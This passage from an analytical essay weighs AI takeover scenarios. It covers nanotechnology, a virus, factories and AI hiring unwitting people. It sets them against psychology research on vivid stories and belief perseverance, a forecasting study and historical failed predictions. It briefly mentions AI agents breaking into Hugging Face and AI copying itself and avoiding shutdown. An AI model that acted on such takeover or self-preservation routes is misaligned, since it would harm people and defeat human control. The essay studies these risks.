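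These results concern ability, and a model that can break into a test network won't necessarily choose to attack anyone. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, but that doesn't show that an AI wants power over humanity. Someone who becomes more confident in the capability claim because of such results still needs separate evidence about AI goals to be equally confident in catastrophe.

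### Laboratory work

Titotal's main objection to rapid nanotechnology was that experiments take time. Biology and materials science are better tests of this objection than mathematics and hacking. Those two fields can't test it, because in both an AI finds out almost at once whether an attempt has worked.

Automated laboratories can speed up experiments in both fields. In some areas of chemistry and biology, AI systems already choose experiments for robots to run, which saves time people would spend on planning and routine handling. But cells still take time to grow and reactions take time to finish, and the robots can do only what they are equipped to do. The 2026 experiments on silicon show how specialized that equipment can be. Virus design is also less advanced than protein design. Some experts expect AI to produce working viruses to order, while others are skeptical.

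This evidence is limited, but it mostly supports titotal. AI has sped up thinking much more than it has sped up finding out how unfamiliar materials behave. Suppose a project takes ten years, with five spent on thinking and five on experiments. Making the thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total to just over five years. An AI would have to run the experiments much faster, or need far fewer of them, to finish in one year.

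Even people who expect fast AI progress accept that the need to run experiments can slow an AI down. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as humans, but they speed up progress in AI algorithms only about 50-fold because they have to wait for computers to run their tests.

A superintelligence might need fewer experiments, and today's models are a limited guide to what it could do. AlphaFold has spared biologists many measurements, but only because it could learn from earlier ones. If a superintelligence needed years of laboratory work, Sable's virus and its week of nanotechnology would become much less plausible. The factories in *AI 2027* would lose less plausibility, since people would be paying for the experiments and helping to run them.

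## How people react to failed examples, and how other claims fared

Readers of titotal's post could use Bayes' rule to calculate how far their confidence should fall when an example fails, but few are likely to have done so. Psychology experiments suggest that a vivid story can raise people's confidence too much, and that some of the extra confidence remains after they learn the story is wrong.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

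In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half of them gave an average estimate of 2.2 percent for a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half gave an average of 3.1 percent for a California earthquake causing such a flood. The earthquake flood can't be likelier, because an earthquake in California is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

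Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts or planners. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47 percent.

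Tversky and Kahneman suspect that when people estimate how likely a cause and its effect are to both occur, they think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this raises their estimate. The nanotechnology story could work the same way. Someone who can't imagine how an AI could kill everyone hears about mail-order proteins and a person with a beaker, and each step seems to follow from the last. The story may then seem more probable than the vague claim it illustrates, although each added step can only make it less probable.

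But the experiments don't show which estimates were wrong. The students who read about the earthquake may have exaggerated the danger, or the others may have overlooked that earthquakes can cause floods. So people who became more confident after hearing the nanotechnology story weren't necessarily fooled, since it may have drawn their attention to a real possibility. Tversky and Kahneman say scenarios can help show that something is feasible, but the nanotechnology story can do that only if its steps would work.

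They also say they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how common the errors are in ordinary life. The error rate also depends on the wording. In one version of a question about heart attacks, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. In another version, which had students estimate how many men out of 100 fit each description, only 25 percent did so.

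Later studies of the conjunction effect have had mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested 1,032 people on two character sketches. For Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, one group estimated that about 10 in 100 people like her would be bank tellers, while a separate group estimated that about 19 in 100 would be bank tellers and feminists. The sketch of James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, produced no such error. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, rewording the Linda problem cut the share of wrong answers from 64 to 39 percent. These are all judgments about people, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

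Just imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

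Repetition may strengthen the effect. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) reports this for events people imagined in their own lives. Yudkowsky's followers had about a decade to picture the nanotechnology story.

But imagining something can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Reynolds and three colleagues asked students to imagine catching an unfamiliar disease. The students thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. People who can't picture a diamondoid bacterium may become less worried about AI when they hear the story, which is no more reasonable than becoming too worried.

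### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested what happens when people learn that their evidence was worthless. In the second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. For half the students, the successful man preferred risky choices and the unsuccessful man cautious ones, while the other half read the reverse. Some students then learned that the researchers had made both men up.

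All the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters in general would choose the risky option. Among those who hadn't learned of the deception, the first half expected good firefighters to choose it 54 percentage points more often than bad ones, and the second half expected them to choose it 57 points less often, a gap of 111 points between the two halves. The gap was still 54 points among those who knew the men were fictional, though it should have disappeared.

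A third group had to explain the pattern in writing before learning that it was invented. Their gap was 74 points. (Writing an explanation had a statistically significant effect on a score combining three measures, but not on this measure alone.) Some students wrote about a brave man who runs into a burning building, others about a careful man who weighs the risks first. Once students had thought of such an explanation, it no longer depended on the two men. In interviews afterward, students said they had understood the correction but considered it largely irrelevant to what real firefighters are like.

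Readers of titotal's post may similarly give up on diamondoid bacteria but keep the idea that an AI could hire people who don't know who they are working for. That is reasonable, because the idea doesn't depend on the chemistry. Anderson and colleagues accept that a bad example can draw attention to a real mechanism. But their two groups of students kept opposite beliefs about the same question, so they couldn't both have learned something true about firefighters.

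Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, replicated the basic result with 366 people, most of them in Britain. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that risk-taking made no difference to a firefighter's success, participants started at an average of 4.26. After reading about an invented study, they rose to 5.55. After learning that it was invented, they fell only to 5.10, about a third of the way back.

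Siebert and Siebert then tested ways to help the 251 people who had kept some of the false belief. Warning them about this kind of bias helped somewhat, as did asking them to write their own arguments for the opposite view. Giving them three ready-made arguments worked much better. The group that received those arguments had started the experiment at 3.99 and ended at 3.87.

People sometimes give up false information more readily than this. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news stories about COVID-19 and then explaining in detail that the stories were false. Belief in the stories had declined, and the stories no longer had their small effects on people's plans, such as whether to download a contact-tracing app. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers had led 52 percent of participants to believe in an event that never happened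 to them. Immediately after an explanation, only 6.8 percent still believed it.

One likely reason for the difference is that these corrections were about particular events, while the firefighter experiments were about a general rule that people could find new reasons to believe. If so, readers may stop believing in diamondoid bacteria fairly easily but find it much harder to reconsider what the story led them to believe about superintelligence.

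### Undoing the story's effect

Readers who found the nanotechnology story convincing should try to remove whatever confidence it gave them. They can start by estimating how likely they would consider an AI takeover if they had never heard the story. Few people can do this precisely, but someone who remembers being unconvinced until they read about the mail-order proteins has some reason to think their estimate would be lower.

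It may also help to think of reasons why a superintelligence might fail, such as slow experiments or its need for human workers. Siebert and Siebert's result shouldn't be taken as a general method, though, because their ready-made arguments all favored one side. Those arguments may have returned people to their original beliefs only because they happened to be about as persuasive as the invented study. A fairer method is to explain both possibilities before seeing the evidence. Siebert and Siebert report that Anderson found this effective in later work, but it takes a lot of effort, and most people have already heard the takeover story.

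Replacing a debunked story with a list of other routes to catastrophe can make people overconfident. *Mind Wide Open* describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine many scenarios for the breakup of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Tetlock found that the experts then gave so many outcomes high probabilities that the total came to well over 100 percent. Someone who imagines a virus, a robot army and a cyberattack in turn could overestimate the risk in the same way, even if each is a real possibility.

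Other readers will overreact and lose far more confidence than they gained from the story. The experiments on discredited evidence mostly found that people change their minds too little, but the people who rejected all of AI risk because "diamondoid bacteria" sounded absurd changed theirs too much.

### A long debate that changed few minds

People might react more sensibly if they had weeks to discuss the evidence with someone who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute summarized the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* and published the full report in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

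After discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times the skeptics'.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, findings about dimers on diamond would presumably change their views even less.

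Both groups expected AI to become extremely capable this century. They disagreed more about how quickly this would happen, whether people would adapt in time, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Each group also thought the other had to prove its case. The skeptics thought a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed very strong evidence, while the worried group thought creating something smarter than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

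The skeptics and the worried group were much closer on a broader question. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this result one of the most thought-provoking. The result suggests that much of the disagreement is about how soon and how completely things could go wrong, which are also the subjects of the nanotechnology story's boldest claims.

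The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed. The lack of movement in their views also doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn, since people who already know the main arguments have little reason to change their minds on hearing them again. But the two estimates for 2100 can't both be close to the truth, so at least one group changed its mind far too little.

### The peppered moth

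Some other famous claims have survived the loss of a well-known example, and some have not. For decades, biology textbooks illustrated natural selection with the peppered moth. Most of these moths in Britain were pale until the 19th century, when soot blackened the trees and a dark form became more common in industrial areas. The usual explanation was that birds ate whichever moths were easier to see.

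In the 1950s, the biologist Bernard Kettlewell tested this by releasing marked moths and counting how many he recaptured. In a polluted wood near Birmingham, he recaptured about 28 percent of the dark moths and 13 percent of the pale ones. In a clean wood in Dorset, he recaptured 6 percent of the dark moths and 13 percent of the pale ones.

Biologists later pointed out serious flaws in Kettlewell's experiments. He had released the moths by day onto tree trunks, where they don't usually rest, and in unnaturally large numbers. Some textbook photographs showed dead moths pinned or glued in place. In 1998, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne compared his dismay to what he felt as a child when he learned that his father was Santa Claus. Creationists cited the flaws as evidence against evolution.

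Michael Majerus, a Cambridge geneticist who had described many of these problems, then ran a better experiment. Over six years he released 4,864 moths at low densities in an unpolluted rural area and let them choose where to rest during the night. Birds ate more of the dark moths, which were about 9 percent less likely than the pale ones to survive each day. Majerus died in 2009, and colleagues published the full results in 2012.

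The example recovered, but even if it hadn't, biologists would have had little reason to doubt natural selection, because they had watched it happen in many other species. For instance, bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and the beaks of Galápagos finches changed measurably after a drought killed the birds that couldn't crack large seeds.

### The Himalayan glaciers

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers that size can't melt so fast. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article based on one scientist's remarks. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

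The date appeared in one paragraph of a volume of nearly 1,000 pages, and most people heard of it only because it was wrong, so it had done much less to persuade people of global warming than the nanotechnology story did for AI risk. The evidence that humans are warming the planet came from thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements and well-tested physics, none of which depended on the date.

The narrower claim that the glaciers are shrinking also held up. In 2023 the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, a research organization in Kathmandu, reported that glaciers in the region had lost ice 65 percent faster in the 2010s than in the decade before. It warned that the glaciers could lose up to 80 percent of their volume by 2100 if emissions stay high. The mistake did show that the IPCC's checking was poor, and it gave people a reason to take a closer look at other claims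 in the same volume that relied on similar sources.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In 1983, Carl Sagan and four other scientists predicted that a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter". Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out, and block sunlight for months or longer. Crops would fail around the world.

Just before the 1991 Gulf War, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of Asia. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600. The sky over the Gulf went dark at midday and temperatures there fell several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests did not suffer. Sagan later listed this warning among his mistakes.

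The fires gave people some reason to doubt nuclear winter, although they weren't a direct test of it, because hundreds of separate wells don't heat the air as a burning city would. Sagan had thought the two were similar enough to support a warning, and nuclear winter also depends on smoke rising to great heights, which didn't happen in the fires.

Later evidence partly restored the credibility of the nuclear winter theory. In 2017, smoke from wildfires in western Canada entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometers and rose to 23 kilometers over the next two months, because sunlight warmed the soot and the air around it. Several teams using modern climate models have also found that a large nuclear war could cause severe cooling. Others dispute how much of a city would burn and how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect. Nuclear winter remains a serious possibility, but nobody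 can test the theory directly without a war.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average person has more to eat.

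Ehrlich had evidence that the population was growing quickly and that many people were hungry, but much less evidence that farming couldn't keep up. New high-yield wheat was already spreading in India and Pakistan when the book came out, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also began to fall in much of the world.

His broad claim, that population growth would soon cause mass starvation, therefore failed along with the forecast. Worries about damage to soils, water and wildlife have held up better, but they rest on other evidence. In a 2009 defense of the book, Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who worked on it with him, called its scenarios a tactical error, because critics treated them as failed predictions even though the book included a disclaimer that none would come true exactly as written. Yudkowsky's defenders make a similar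 point. It is a fair defense of an illustrative story, but not of Ehrlich's opening announcement, which was a plain prediction with a date.

### Which case is AI most like?

In these four cases, how well the broad claim held up depended mostly on how much support it had besides the failed example. Natural selection and global warming had a great deal and were barely affected. Nuclear winter had some and is still disputed. Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine had little and collapsed.

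This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is easy to say which claims had good support after seeing which ones survived. The cases are also hand-picked, so they can't show how often a claim survives the loss of its best-known example. Someone else could choose four scares that came to nothing, or four warnings that people wrongly ignored.

The claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity is most like the claim about nuclear winter. It has support that doesn't depend on nanotechnology, including the possibility of a slow takeover through factories that people build. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so this support comes from reasoning and partial comparisons, much as the case for nuclear winter comes from models and wildfires. The failed examples also cast doubt on steps that other versions of these claims need, namely the rise of the smoke in nuclear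 winter and rapid invention without years of experiments in many takeover scenarios.

Advocates of the AI claim can't yet test the whole claim with a better experiment, as Majerus did. They can test parts of it, for example by measuring how much laboratory work AI systems need to develop something new. Partial evidence of this kind can make a damaged claim more credible, as evidence from the Canadian wildfires did for nuclear winter, though that evidence could just as well have made nuclear winter less credible.

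Ehrlich's mistake is mainly a reason for caution about the further claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. He correctly predicted that the population would keep growing, but he was wrong that people would fail to respond. Anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe also has to judge whether governments and companies will act in time. Governments and companies may have a harder task than the wheat breeders, who could test a new variety and try again the next season if it failed. People may not get a second attempt if an AI gains lasting control.
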